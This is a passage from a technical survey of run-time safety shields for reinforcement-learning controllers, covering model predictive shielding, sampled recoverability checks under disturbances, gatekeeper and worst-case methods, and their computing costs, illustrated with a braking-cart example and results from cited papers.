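Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles, with five training runs each. On the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield with the planner intervened 21.3 times per episode on average, 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, which intervened 90.4 times. The improvement varied widely between tasks. In one task, where a two-wheeled robot had to pass obstacles moving in small circles, interventions fell only from 144.9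 to 105.2, a difference about as large as the spread between training runs. This task accounts for more than half of the planner shield's remaining interventions across the eight tasks.

The planner led to a higher return in seven of the eight dynamic tasks and the same return in the eighth. Averaged over all 13 tasks, the return was about 40% higher than with ordinary shielding. The paper's figure of 29% appears to be the same gap as a percentage of the higher return.

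The effect on learning was clearest in one of the fixed tasks, where an obstacle stood between the start and the goal. The agent trained with the planner had an average return of 20.2, while the one trained with the ordinary shield had −1.8. The second agent no longer triggered the shield, but it had learned only to avoid the obstacle, not to go around it. In Mountain Car, ordinary shielding had a slightly higher return than the planner (85.1 against 81.2).

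*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to small grid worlds. The agent has a table of estimated rewards from training. When the shield predicts trouble, it copies the part of the table that covers nearby states and updates the copy by simulating the agent with the shield active. The agent then picks an action from the updated copy, and the shield still replaces that action if it is unsafe.

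In one test, Jin and colleagues added obstacles across the route the agent had learned. A shield that could only stop the agent left it stuck in front of them. With a prediction horizon of one step, the agent found a way around without retraining, and its routes were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible. In a second test, a gate opened at the third time step, and the stop-only shield did slightly better because waiting happened to be the best choice. The method finds the best route only if the obstacles stay still. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the grid.

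### Switching to the backup policy later

The check rejects some learned actions needlessly because it always switches to the backup policy after a single learned action. Suppose a cart has to cross a railway line before a distant train arrives. Near the rails, one more learned action followed by braking would leave the cart standing on the track, so the shield stops it in front of the crossing. If the learned policy continued for three seconds, the cart could brake safely on the other side.

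A method called *gatekeeper* also tests switching to the backup policy later. It simulates the learned policy for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup policy, and selects the longest time for which the whole trajectory is safe and ends in the invariant set. Kim and colleagues, including Dimitra Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

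In a hallway simulation, the robot with model predictive shielding kept retreating to a side pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed, then drove to the goal. A simple hand-written controller stood in for the learned policy. It was in control for 87.5% of the steps with gatekeeper and 55.3% with model predictive shielding, compared with 100% and 67.5% in the highway simulation. These percentages are averages over five runs per scenario.

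Switching later requires a longer forecast. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated up to 10 seconds of normal driving followed by 12 seconds of recovery, so it had to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. If the designer shortens the period of normal driving too much, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

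## Checking under random disturbances

The run-time check simulates the backup policy once, which is enough when the dynamics are exact. If random disturbances act on the system, two simulations from the same state can end differently.

After the learned policy's first action in the earlier example, the cart was 9.085 m from the wall at 9.3 m/s. It needed 8.65 m to stop, so it had 0.44 m to spare. Now suppose the track is oily, and in each 0.1-second braking step there is a 1% chance that the wheels slip and the cart doesn't slow down. A slip at 9.3 m/s adds 0.93 m to the stopping distance, so the cart hits the wall. A single slip at 4.3 m/s or less adds at most 0.43 m, so the cart still stops in time. Across all possible patterns of slips, the cart has about a 90% chance of stopping in time. A simulation with random slips would therefore approve the action about nine times out of ten, and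 one without slips would always approve it.

### Recoverable with high probability

With disturbances, the dynamics become xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where wₜ is the disturbance at step t. Fixing the sequence w₀, w₁, …, w_N determines the outcome of the simulation. Bastani and colleagues call a state *ε-recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε over these sequences, one learned action followed by at most N backup steps brings the system into the invariant set without leaving the safe states. The definition includes the learned action because its result is now random too, so the check has to start from the current state. The cart on the oily track is ε-recoverable for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.05.

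The backup policy must keep the system in the invariant set whatever the disturbances do, because the simulation ends there. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that disturbances never exceed a known size. In the earlier one-variable example, the controlled system moved from p to 0.5p + p³, and every interval from −r to r was invariant for r up to about 0.71. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 is added at each step, the condition becomes

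0.5r + r³ + 0.1 ≤ r,

which holds only for r between about 0.22 and 0.57. In a smaller interval, a single disturbance can push the system out, and in a larger one the cubic term is too strong. If disturbances can exceed about 0.136, no such interval exists. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) likewise notes that making a backup set robust to disturbances may make it smaller.

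Refusing an action is no longer always safe either. Suppose a gust pushes the cart forward during an approved action, and the check refuses the next one. The backup policy then takes over, but it may have only an even chance of stopping the cart. The refusal adds no new risk, because the ε allowed when the earlier action was approved already includes this possibility.

### How many simulations are enough

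Computing the exact probability of recovery is usually impractical, so *statistical model predictive shielding*, the method of Bastani and colleagues, tests it with random samples. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. Draw a random sequence of N + 1 disturbances.
2. Simulate one learned action and up to N backup steps with these disturbances.
3. If the system enters an unsafe state or fails to reach the invariant set, refuse the learned action immediately.
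4. Otherwise repeat with a new sequence, and approve the action once K simulations in a row have succeeded.

To choose K, suppose that recovery from the current state fails with probability p, and that p is at least ε, so the check ought to refuse. All K independent simulations succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, which is at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. The designer wants this probability of a false approval to be no more than δ:

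(1 − ε)ᴷ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and solving for K gives

K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the right side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the shield needs 59 samples. Bastani and colleagues also report 59 samples, but they give ε = δ = 0.95, evidently by mistake, since those values would require only one sample.

Halving the tolerance δ to 0.025 raises K from 59 to 72, while halving the tolerance ε to 0.025 instead raises it to 119. K does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the neural network.

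The check often refuses states that meet the 95% requirement, because a single failed simulation is enough for a refusal.

| True probability of recovery | Chance that all 59 simulations succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

To act freely, a learned policy therefore has to stay in states where recovery is almost certain. The cart on the oily track, with a 90% chance of recovery, would almost always have to brake.

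The tolerance δ limits how often the check approves a bad state, but not the share of approved states that are bad. If a learned policy proposed an action with a 5% failure probability at each of 200 steps, the check would approve about ten of those actions, all wrongly.

The samples must also come from the same distribution as the real disturbances. If the wheels slip in 3% of braking steps but the simulation uses 1%, the guarantee from the formula for K does not apply to the real cart.

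### One step and a whole run

The numbers ε = δ = 0.05 describe one decision, but a run contains hundreds or thousands. To cover a whole run, Bastani and colleagues use the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For this sum to stay finite over unlimited time, the tolerances have to shrink. At step t, counting from zero, they set

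εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²) and δₜ = 6δ / (π²(t + 1)²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the tolerances add up to ε and δ. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples the check draws, the shielded system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The table shows what this requires when ε and δ are both 0.05.

| Step | Tolerance for each error | Samples needed |
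| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 114 |
| 10th | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 27,000 |
| 100th | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4.2 million |
| 1,000th | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 570 million |

Faster computers would solve only part of this problem. With 570 million simulations, the check would almost certainly refuse a state from which recovery fails once in a million times, because some of the simulations would fail. With more simulations, the check would refuse more states, until the learned policy hardly ever acted.

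Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to keep ε and δ constant, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee for unlimited time. If the allowed failure probability is 0.05 at every step, the union bound on the total failure probability reaches 1 after 20 steps, so it can't be used to show that a 200-step run is safe, even though the run may be.

The remaining guarantee is that, at each step, the check has at most a 5% chance of approving an action after which recovery would fail with probability 5% or more. A more useful figure is the probability that the check approves an action and recovery then fails, which is p(1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the probability that recovery fails. For K = 59, this is never more than 0.62%, because the check rarely approves an action when p is large, and recovery rarely fails when p is small.

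A run that starts in the invariant set can become unsafe only if recovery fails after some approved action. Adding 0.62% for each of 200 steps gives an upper bound of 124% on the chance of this, which still guarantees nothing. With about 1,500 samples per step, the bound would be below 5%. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the theorem's because it averages over the check's own random draws instead of bounding their effect separately.

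If a designer knows the length of the run, they can also divide the total tolerance equally among the steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* suggests this as an alternative to shrinking tolerances. For 200 steps and a total tolerance of 0.05 for each error, each step gets a tolerance of 0.00025 and needs about 33,000 samples. The paper criticises sampling for scaling poorly at high levels of safety, and calculates the uncertainty analytically instead.

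Part of the difficulty remains even without sampling. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which every action leads to the next state with known probabilities. It proves that a shield can't both guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run and leave unchanged every policy that meets this limit.

The counterexample works like a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that doesn't interfere with either policy has to permit the fatal action in both rooms, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both and always kills the agent. Each run includes only one of the rooms,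 so the shield has no way to check what the policy would have done in the other.

### Estimating a tube around the recovery

An earlier method, *robust model predictive shielding*, uses samples differently. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani first use an optimiser to plan a recovery path from the current state to a safe equilibrium, assuming no disturbances. During the recovery, the backup policy solves another optimisation problem at each step to steer the system back towards this path. The real trajectory should then stay within a *tube* around the planned path.

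The method estimates the tube's width by simulating many disturbed recoveries. For each time step, it fits a box around the sampled deviations from the plan. The check approves the learned action if the planned path, widened by these boxes, stays within the safe states and ends inside the invariant set.

The difficulty is knowing how much of the true distribution lies outside the boxes. For n state variables, Li and Bastani use a bound from statistical learning theory that requires M samples, with

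M ≥ (n log(2eM/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²,

where e is the base of natural logarithms. For four variables and ε = δ = 0.05, M is about 17,900. The later method needs 59 samples because it only asks whether each simulated recovery succeeds, without estimating the shape of a set. As Bastani and colleagues put it, the requirement falls from order n/ε² to order 1/ε, leaving out logarithmic factors.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the tube method, because a sharper bound exists for the smallest box around the samples. A four-dimensional box has eight faces, so if at least one sample falls in the outermost ε/8 of the distribution at each face, the box misses at most ε in total. This argument requires only about 810 samples for ε = δ = 0.05, so much of the gap comes from the bound that Li and Bastani chose.

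Each calculation covers the box for one time step. To cover a recovery of T steps, Li and Bastani add up the errors of T + 1 boxes. They prove that if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one probably is too, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make the whole run safe. Their disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so every step carries some risk of a disturbance that no controller could correct.

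The full method was too slow to run at every step, so they used two shortcuts. They computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from sampled trajectories without proving it was invariant. Bastani and colleagues object that these shortcuts invalidate the safety guarantee, and the 2020 version of the earlier paper concedes this.

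Li and Bastani tested the method in simulations of a cart-pole and two kinds of moving particle among random obstacles, with 50 scenarios for each of three random seeds. Small random disturbances changed the velocities at each step. The robust shield kept every run safe, whereas a shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. On the hardest task, where the particle had to steer like a vehicle, robust shielding reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

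Li and Bastani attribute the perfect safety record to the conservative tubes, which make the controller safer than the theory guarantees. If the runs were independent, 150 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

### Safety and progress in the 2021 experiments

Bastani and colleagues tested statistical model predictive shielding with a recovery horizon of 100 and 59 samples per step. They used the cart-pole and the bicycle from the 2019 experiments, each in its original form and in a harder version. As before, the harder versions had longer runs for the cart-pole and larger obstacles for the bicycle. This time, random noise also disturbed the cart-pole's state and the bicycle's actions.

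| Task | Learned policy alone | With the shield | Progress with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole, original | mostly safe | safe in all 100 runs | the learned and recovery policies took turns |
| Cart-pole, longer and noisy | very unsafe | safe in all 100 runs | eventually only balanced the pole |
| Bicycle, original | had an accident at some point in nearly every run | safe in all 100 runs | stopped for good in about half of the runs |
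| Bicycle, larger obstacles and noise | very unsafe | safe in all 100 runs | stood still almost all the time |

Safety per step has to be distinguished from safety per run. In the original bicycle task, the unshielded bicycle was safe for most of each run but almost always hit something before the end.

The shield prevented the accidents, but the bicycle often got stuck, as it had in 2019. A learned policy without randomness always proposes the same action in the same state, so when the bicycle is stopped in front of an obstacle, the shield can keep rejecting the same action forever.

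A recovery horizon of zero again gave perfect safety but no progress, so the perfect safety scores are not evidence that the sampled check is accurate. The evidence for the check is that the full method allowed more progress than the version without recovery and was just as safe.

The results are much better than the guarantee for constant tolerances, which gives no information about 200 steps. The harder tasks also fall outside the theorem's assumptions because their noise was Gaussian. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no bounded region is strictly invariant under it.

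The other two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, come from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The half-cheetah had to run without letting its head drop below a certain height, and its learned policy sometimes failed even under the original conditions. The ant had to avoid an obstacle, which Bastani and colleagues moved for a second test. They plot safety and reward for both robots but give no values and don't discuss the results separately. Because the invariant sets for both robots were only estimates, no proof supports these results.

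### Preparing for the worst disturbance

A *worst-case check* approves an action only if recovery succeeds against every disturbance within a stated bound. It doesn't require the probability of each disturbance. As long as the bound holds, every approved state is guaranteed to be recoverable, so the risk doesn't build up over a run and the induction proof for the undisturbed system still works.

Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by anything from 4 to 5 m/s². At 9.3 m/s, it needs 10.8 m to stop if the braking is always at its weakest, so a worst-case check rejects a state with 10.3 m left. If the braking strength is instead drawn uniformly and independently at each step, the cart typically stops within about 9.6 m, and the distance varies by only about 0.16 m, so a sampled check would almost always approve the same state.

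The better answer depends on why the braking varies. With independent patches of oil, weak and strong steps mostly cancel out, and the worst-case check gives up performance for very little added safety. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s² throughout, the cart hits the wall at about 2 m/s. The method of Bastani and colleagues can handle disturbances that are linked within a run, but only if the designer knows about the link and draws whole sequences that include it.

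A tight bound is not always available. A worst-case check would never let the cart move on the oily track, because the wheels could slip at every step. The worst-case shield for brakes that sometimes fail has the same problem.

The worst disturbance for the cart is obviously the weakest braking. It is harder to identify for a walking robot, because a push that looks harmless now may combine badly with a later one. Trying only the largest and smallest disturbance at each of 100 steps would take 2¹⁰⁰ simulations and could still miss the worst case, which may lie in between. A worst-case check therefore usually computes a set that contains every possible trajectory.

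*Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) does this using a single simulation of a system with twice as many variables. For the cart, the simulation tracks the smallest and largest possible distance to the wall and the smallest and largest possible speed. The smallest distance shrinks at the largest speed, and the largest speed falls at the rate of the weakest braking. At each moment, these four numbers define a box that contains every state the cart could be in. The paper shows how to use such boxes in a shield that adjusts the learned action. Its example is a convoy of vehicles that must keep their distance.

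The method needs a formula that separates increasing influences from decreasing ones. Such a formula exists for every system of the kind studied, but finding a suitable one generally takes expert knowledge. A box can also contain many states that the system could never reach, which leads to false refusals.

Another option is to train a second neural network as an opponent to find damaging disturbances. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses one because searching for the worst disturbance at every step takes a lot of computation. But the trained opponent finds only a locally worst disturbance, so the check may miss a more dangerous one and approve a state from which recovery would fail.

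A disturbance bound chosen before deployment may be larger than necessary for most of a mission. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing canyon in a laboratory, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed its flight. A regression model used recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the average disturbance and its spread over the next few steps. The shield then checked every disturbance within three standard deviations of the predicted average. They report that this restricted training less than a fixed worst-case bound, without compromising safety.

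A learned bound brings back some of the problems of random sampling. If the bound is three standard deviations from the average, about 0.27% of Gaussian disturbances exceed it. Even with perfect predictions and independent disturbances, the chance that at least one disturbance along a given axis exceeds the bound within 200 steps would be about 42%. Most such disturbances would exceed it only slightly and might do no harm, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover them. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also exclude sudden events, such as a person pushing the drone, because recent flight data can't predict them.

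## What the check costs in computing time

The learned policy needs only one pass through a neural network to choose an action. The run-time check adds at most N simulated steps, and under random disturbances it repeats the simulation K times. All of this has to finish within one control period, which is 20 milliseconds (ms) for the cart-pole in the 2026 verification competition.

### The cost formula

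Let c_learned be the time for one learned action, c_sim the time for one step of the simulator, and c_backup the time for one backup action, including the tests of whether the state is safe and whether it lies in the invariant set. One decision then takes at most

c_learned + K · (c_sim + N · (c_sim + c_backup)).

The shield computes the learned action only once because every simulation starts from the same state. With N = 100 and K = 59, the check needs up to 5,959 simulator steps and 5,900 backup actions. Bastani gives the computing time as proportional to N without disturbances, and Bastani and colleagues give it as proportional to N × K with sampling.

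The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula and affects only the time per step. A linear backup controller needs four multiplications per step for the cart-pole, which has four state variables, and 48 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four motors. If the backup policy is a network with 200 hidden units, it needs 1,000 multiplications for the cart-pole and 3,200 for the quadrotor.

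A slow simulator can still make the check impossible. The check has to simulate N control periods, K times over, within one real control period, so the simulator has to run about N × K times faster than real time. For N = 100 and K = 59, that is 5,900 times faster. A short formula for a cart's motion can run that fast, but a simulator that computes how a walking robot's feet strike and slide on the ground may not.

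Halving the control period quadruples the required simulation speed. The same recovery takes twice as many steps, and the computer has half as long to simulate them.

### Measured times

Bastani and colleagues timed their shield for the cart-pole on a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i9 processor. Computing an action took an average of 36.0 ms with the shield and 0.2 ms without it. They describe the slowdown as about 100-fold, since the shield simulates 100 steps, but the ratio of the two times is 180.

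Even a 180-fold slowdown is too low an estimate for the shield tested in the main experiments, which drew 59 samples per step. For ε = δ = 0.05, the setting that requires 59 samples, the reported time is 0.39 seconds per step, or about 6.6 ms per sample. At that rate, only five or six samples fit in 36 ms. With all 59, an action takes nearly 2,000 times as long as it does without the shield.

They also compared their method with robust model predictive shielding, which estimates a tube around the recovery path. They estimated the times for the robust method. The sample counts in the table follow from the formulas for the two methods.

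| ε = δ | Statistical: samples | Statistical: time per step | Robust: samples | Robust: estimated time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | about 3,800 | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | about 17,900 | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | about 605,000 | 1,958 s |

The statistical method is 79 times faster in the first row and 646 times faster in the last. The gap comes entirely from the number of samples, because a single sample takes about 3.2 ms in the robust method, half as long as in the statistical one. With the sharper bound, which needs about 810 samples at ε = δ = 0.05, the robust method would take roughly 2.6 seconds instead of 57, still almost seven times slower than the statistical method.

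Banerjee and colleagues' planner runs only after the check has rejected an action, and it then takes 0.4 seconds per step on average. It builds a tree of possible futures, looking five steps ahead. It expands 100 nodes and tries 10 actions at each, so it examines 1,000 states. Each experiment ran unoptimised Python code on one thread of a 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon processor and one graphics card.

The planner may only use recoverable states, so it must check each of those states for recoverability. This is fast enough at 0.4 ms per state, but with the 59-sample check, which takes 0.39 seconds per state, a single plan would take six and a half minutes.

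Computing time also grows quickly as the search looks further ahead. With 10 actions per node, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and a billion sequences of nine. Banerjee and colleagues counted how many nodes the search expanded before examining 10 states at a given depth. The count grew roughly exponentially between depths of two and nine. They limit the time by fixing the number of expansions in advance, so a deeper search covers a smaller share of the possibilities.

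*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* shows how much the simulator affects computing time. Its shield predicts the cart-pole's motion with Gaussian processes, statistical models fitted to observed data that attach a margin of error to each prediction. On a machine with two NVIDIA A40 graphics cards and a 24-core Xeon processor, choosing one action with N = 100 took 6.5 seconds, even though the shield computed the uncertainty directly instead of drawing samples. That is about a thousand times as long as one sample took in the 2021 experiments, for a system with the same number of state variables.

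Computing the uncertainty directly takes no longer when the safety requirement is stricter. In the same paper, a sampling version took 8.9 seconds with five samples and 116 seconds with 5,000. A failure tolerance of 0.0001 per step would require about 46,000 samples. If the time grew in proportion beyond 5,000 samples, choosing a single action would take about 18 minutes.

| Computation | Time per decision | Control periods of 20 ms |
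| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy alone, 2021 | 0.2 ms | 0.01 |
| Statistical shield, 36 ms measurement | 36 ms | 1.8 |
| Statistical shield, ε = δ = 0.05 | 390 ms | 20 |
| Planner after a refusal, 2024 | 400 ms | 20 |
| Statistical shield, ε = δ = 0.01 | 3,030 ms | 152 |
| Gaussian process shield, N = 100, 2026 | 6,495 ms | 325 |

Only the unshielded policy meets a 20 ms deadline. The delays did no harm in the experiments because the simulation pauses the cart until the program has finished computing, whereas a real cart would keep moving.

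Better software could probably close much of the gap for simple machines. The cart-pole's recovery network needs about 1,000 multiplications per action, so 59 simulations of 100 steps need about six million. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish them in 6 ms. The simulator adds some work, but the 390 ms that Bastani and colleagues measured is probably mostly software overhead. Banerjee and colleagues also expect large savings from rewriting their planner in C++ and spreading the work over several processor cores.

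### When the answer arrives late

If the shield ignores its own computing time, it can approve an action that is no longer safe. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at a constant 9 m/s, and the check takes 0.1 seconds, a full control period. The shield calculates from the measured state that one step of acceleration would leave the cart 9.085 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 8.65 m, so it approves the action. But the cart travels 0.9 m during the check, so the same acceleration would actually leave it 8.185 m from the wall, which is too close to stop in time.

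By then, the cart is only 9.1 m from the wall. After the approved acceleration, it has 8.19 m left but needs 8.65 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s even if it brakes immediately. The simulation was accurate except that it started from the wrong position.

The remedy is to start from the state in which the new action will take effect. While the machine carries out the current action uₜ, the shield

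1. predicts the next state, x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ),
2. computes the learned policy's action for that state, u = π̂(x̂ₜ₊₁),
3. checks whether f(x̂ₜ₊₁, u) is recoverable.

In the example, the check now starts from 9.1 m, finds that accelerating would lead to a crash, and rejects it. The cart brakes and stops 1 m short of the wall. If the model is exact, the predicted state is the real one, so the safety proof still holds. Under disturbances, the prediction is uncertain, so each simulation must include a random disturbance for the time the check takes.

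Prediction makes a slow check safe, but the delay still reduces the cart's performance. A shield that can decide only every 0.4 seconds, instead of every 0.1, has to check that the cart can still stop after accelerating for that whole interval. At 9 m/s, this increases the free track required from 9.6 m to 14.2 m, so the shield has to reject the learned policy much earlier.

Computing times also vary, so the statistical shield, like Bastani's original one, can treat an unfinished check as a refusal. The program can compute the backup action first and replace it with the learned action only if the check succeeds in time. If the check runs first and uses up the whole period, there may be no action ready.

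With random sampling, a timeout mainly blocks actions that should be approved, because only an approval needs all K simulations. If 59 simulations take 390 ms and the deadline is 20 ms, the check never approves the learned policy's actions, even in perfectly safe states.

Approving an action after fewer simulations would weaken the guarantee. At 6.6 ms each, three simulations fit into 20 ms, but a state from which recovery succeeds only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all three. With 59 simulations, a state has the same 5% chance of passing them all if recovery succeeds 95% of the time.

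### Stopping early and working in parallel

A simulation can end as soon as the outcome is clear. The cart needs 19 braking steps to stop from 9.3 m/s, so a recovery horizon of 100 takes no longer to check than a horizon of 19. Bastani and colleagues note that the running time is proportional to N only in the worst case, because the recovery policy may reach the invariant set in fewer than N steps.

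The shield can also stop drawing samples after the first failure. If recovery fails with probability p, the average number of simulations is (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ)/p. For K = 59 and 6.6 ms per simulation, this gives the following averages.

| Chance that recovery succeeds | Average number of simulations | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 13 ms |
| 90% | 10 | 66 ms |
| 99% | 45 | 295 ms |
| 100% | 59 | 389 ms |

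Stopping early therefore saves the most time in dangerous states and none in the safest ones. It reduces the average time, which helps during training or when several programs share a processor, but it doesn't shorten the longest check, which has to meet the deadline.

Parallel computing can shorten the check because the K simulations are independent and can run on different processor cores at the same time. With eight cores, 59 simulations take eight rounds, or about 53 ms. With 59 cores, they take one round of 6.6 ms, ignoring the time needed to distribute the work. Adding more cores can't shorten that round, because each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one.

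Sharing work similarly saved time in the 2026 Gaussian process experiments. Raising the number of samples from five to 1,000 increased the time only from 8.9 to 15.2 seconds, because all the samples share the same evaluation of the learned model. Beyond 1,000 samples, testing every sampled state against the safety limits accounted for most of the time, and 5,000 samples took more than seven times as long as 1,000.

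A designer can also reduce the work per step. Computing the invariant region at every step would be slow, so Bastani's cart-pole shield just shifts a stored region to the cart's current position.

### Keeping the last certified plan

In model predictive shielding, the machine must switch to the backup policy if even one check misses its deadline. The gatekeeper method allows longer delays because it also tests switching to the backup policy later. If it has certified 10 seconds of normal driving, the next check can take several seconds without interrupting the drive.

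In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the shield runs new simulations only when something triggers an update. Between updates, it does one subtraction per control period to deduct the elapsed time from the certified driving time, and the learned policy continues until that time runs out.

Each update can take much more computation than an ordinary check. Suppose the shield simulates up to 10 seconds of normal driving and 12 seconds of recovery, in steps of 0.1 seconds. It can run the normal driving once, in 100 steps, and then run a recovery from each of the 101 possible switching times. If every recovery takes 120 steps, the total is 12,220 simulated steps, compared with 121 for model predictive shielding.

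Kim and colleagues start with the latest switching time and stop at the first one that works. If the latest one succeeds, the update takes only 220 steps. They also note that the search can run in parallel, since the recoveries don't depend on each other.

In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) compare this search with solving the full planning problem. Their simulated aircraft fly in formation while avoiding obstacles and zones covered by weapons. IPOPT, a general optimisation program, computes the entire path and all the control commands, whereas gatekeeper searches for only one number, the switching time. They report that gatekeeper found solutions close to the best possible in 1% of the time IPOPT needed.

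They also derive a limit on how much worse the simpler search's plan can be than the best one. The full problem penalises every deviation from the planned flight path. Until the switch, gatekeeper follows that path exactly and incurs no penalty. No solution can have a penalty below zero, so gatekeeper's plan is worse than the best one by at most the penalty it collects after the switch. The shield can calculate this limit during the flight. If it is small, a longer search could improve the plan only slightly.

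If no new plan passes the check, the aircraft keeps following the last certified plan, which includes a safe recovery. This works as long as the conditions assumed in the certification still hold. Agrawal and Panagou require the plan to stay within the region that the aircraft's sensors have shown to be safe. If another aircraft unexpectedly enters that region, or wind pushes the aircraft off its path, the stored plan may no longer be safe. The time gained by certifying a long plan is most useful when the surroundings are predictable.

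### Using the time between decisions

Some controllers have much longer than 20 ms between decisions. A warehouse robot may choose a direction only at junctions and spend three seconds driving from one to the next. *Online shielding* uses that time to work out which directions will be safe at the next junction, so the shield only has to look up the answer when the robot arrives.

If the robot takes three seconds to reach a junction, the shield has 150 times as long to compute as it would in a 20 ms control period, but it has to check every situation the robot could find on arrival. If two other robots could each be in any of 10 places, there are 100 combinations, and with three directions the shield has to check 300 cases. If it can't finish in time, the robot can wait at the junction as long as standing still is safe, but this would not work for an aircraft.

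### Rough answers that improve with time

A worst-case check can produce a rough bound quickly and then refine it until the deadline, an approach known as *real-time reachability*. Each bound is an over-approximation that includes every state the system could reach, so the shield can stop after any round and approve the action if the latest bound contains no unsafe states.

For example, the shield could bound the cart's stopping distance by dividing the braking time into n equal intervals and assuming that the cart travels through each interval at the speed it had when that interval began. Full braking from 9.3 m/s takes 1.86 seconds, and the bound is 8.65 × (1 + 1/n) metres.

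| Intervals | Bound on the stopping distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.3 m |
| 2 | 13.0 m |
| 4 | 10.8 m |
| 8 | 9.7 m |
| 16 | 9.2 m |
| 32 | 8.9 m |

A cart with 20 m of free track passes in the first round, but one with 9.085 m passes only in the sixth, after 63 intervals in total. If time runs out before then, the shield blocks a safe action. The check is therefore quick on easy cases and wrong only near the boundary, where its mistakes cause unnecessary braking.

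A sampled check's answers don't improve in the same way. Even if the first ten simulations succeed, the eleventh may fail, so a partial result supports only a weaker guarantee.

### Predicting the answer with a network

Engineers can also train a neural network on the check's past results to estimate directly whether a state is recoverable. A network the size of the cart-pole policy would produce an estimate in about 0.2 ms, however long the recovery takes.

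If the shield relies on the network alone, it loses its guarantee, because the network could wrongly classify a state as recoverable. The shield keeps its guarantee if it runs a full simulation to confirm every approval the network predicts and skips the simulation only when the network predicts a refusal.

However, this saves time only on refusals. Approvals take as long as before, plus the time for the prediction. With random sampling, refusals are usually faster than approvals already, so the saving is small.

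The prediction is more useful for deciding what to simulate first. In gatekeeper, a network could predict a switching time, and the shield could certify it with a single simulation instead of trying dozens. A bad prediction would waste time or shorten the certified drive, but it couldn't make an unsafe plan pass.

### The cost during training

Training takes far more steps than a typical test, so even a moderate delay per step adds up. Banerjee and colleagues trained each agent on the moving-obstacle tasks for 200,000 steps. Choosing that many actions takes 40 seconds at 0.2 ms per action and almost 22 hours at 0.39 seconds per action.

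The planner is slow too, but it runs only when the check rejects an action. If that happened in 5% of the 200,000 steps, planning would add a little over an hour.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that the shield takes up most of the training time when it checks every step. Each training run took from several hours to a day. At 6.5 seconds per check, a day allows only about 13,000 checks. The method saves time by doing much of the training inside its learned model, where a crash does no damage and the policy can act without a shield, so only steps in the real environment need checking.

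Bastani trained the policy in a simulator without a shield and added the shield afterwards, which avoided running the check during training. This is reasonable when a good simulator is available, but the policy gets no practice in avoiding refusals. A policy trained with the planner triggers it less often in operation, which saves computing time. However, the ordinary check must still run at every step, and the computer must still handle the occasional step on which the planner needs 0.4 seconds. If the planner misses the deadline, the backup policy can act instead, since it needs no plan.

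## Checking with a learned model or partial observations

In the earlier example, the shield approved the cart's first acceleration with only 0.44 m to spare. That decision depends on the braking strength in the model and on the measured distance and speed. A small error in any of them can make the shield approve an unsafe action.

| Quantity | Value in the check | The cart hits the wall if the true value is |
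| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 5 m/s² | below 4.76 m/s² |
| Distance left after the action | 9.085 m | below 8.65 m |
| Speed after the action | 9.3 m/s | above 9.53 m/s |

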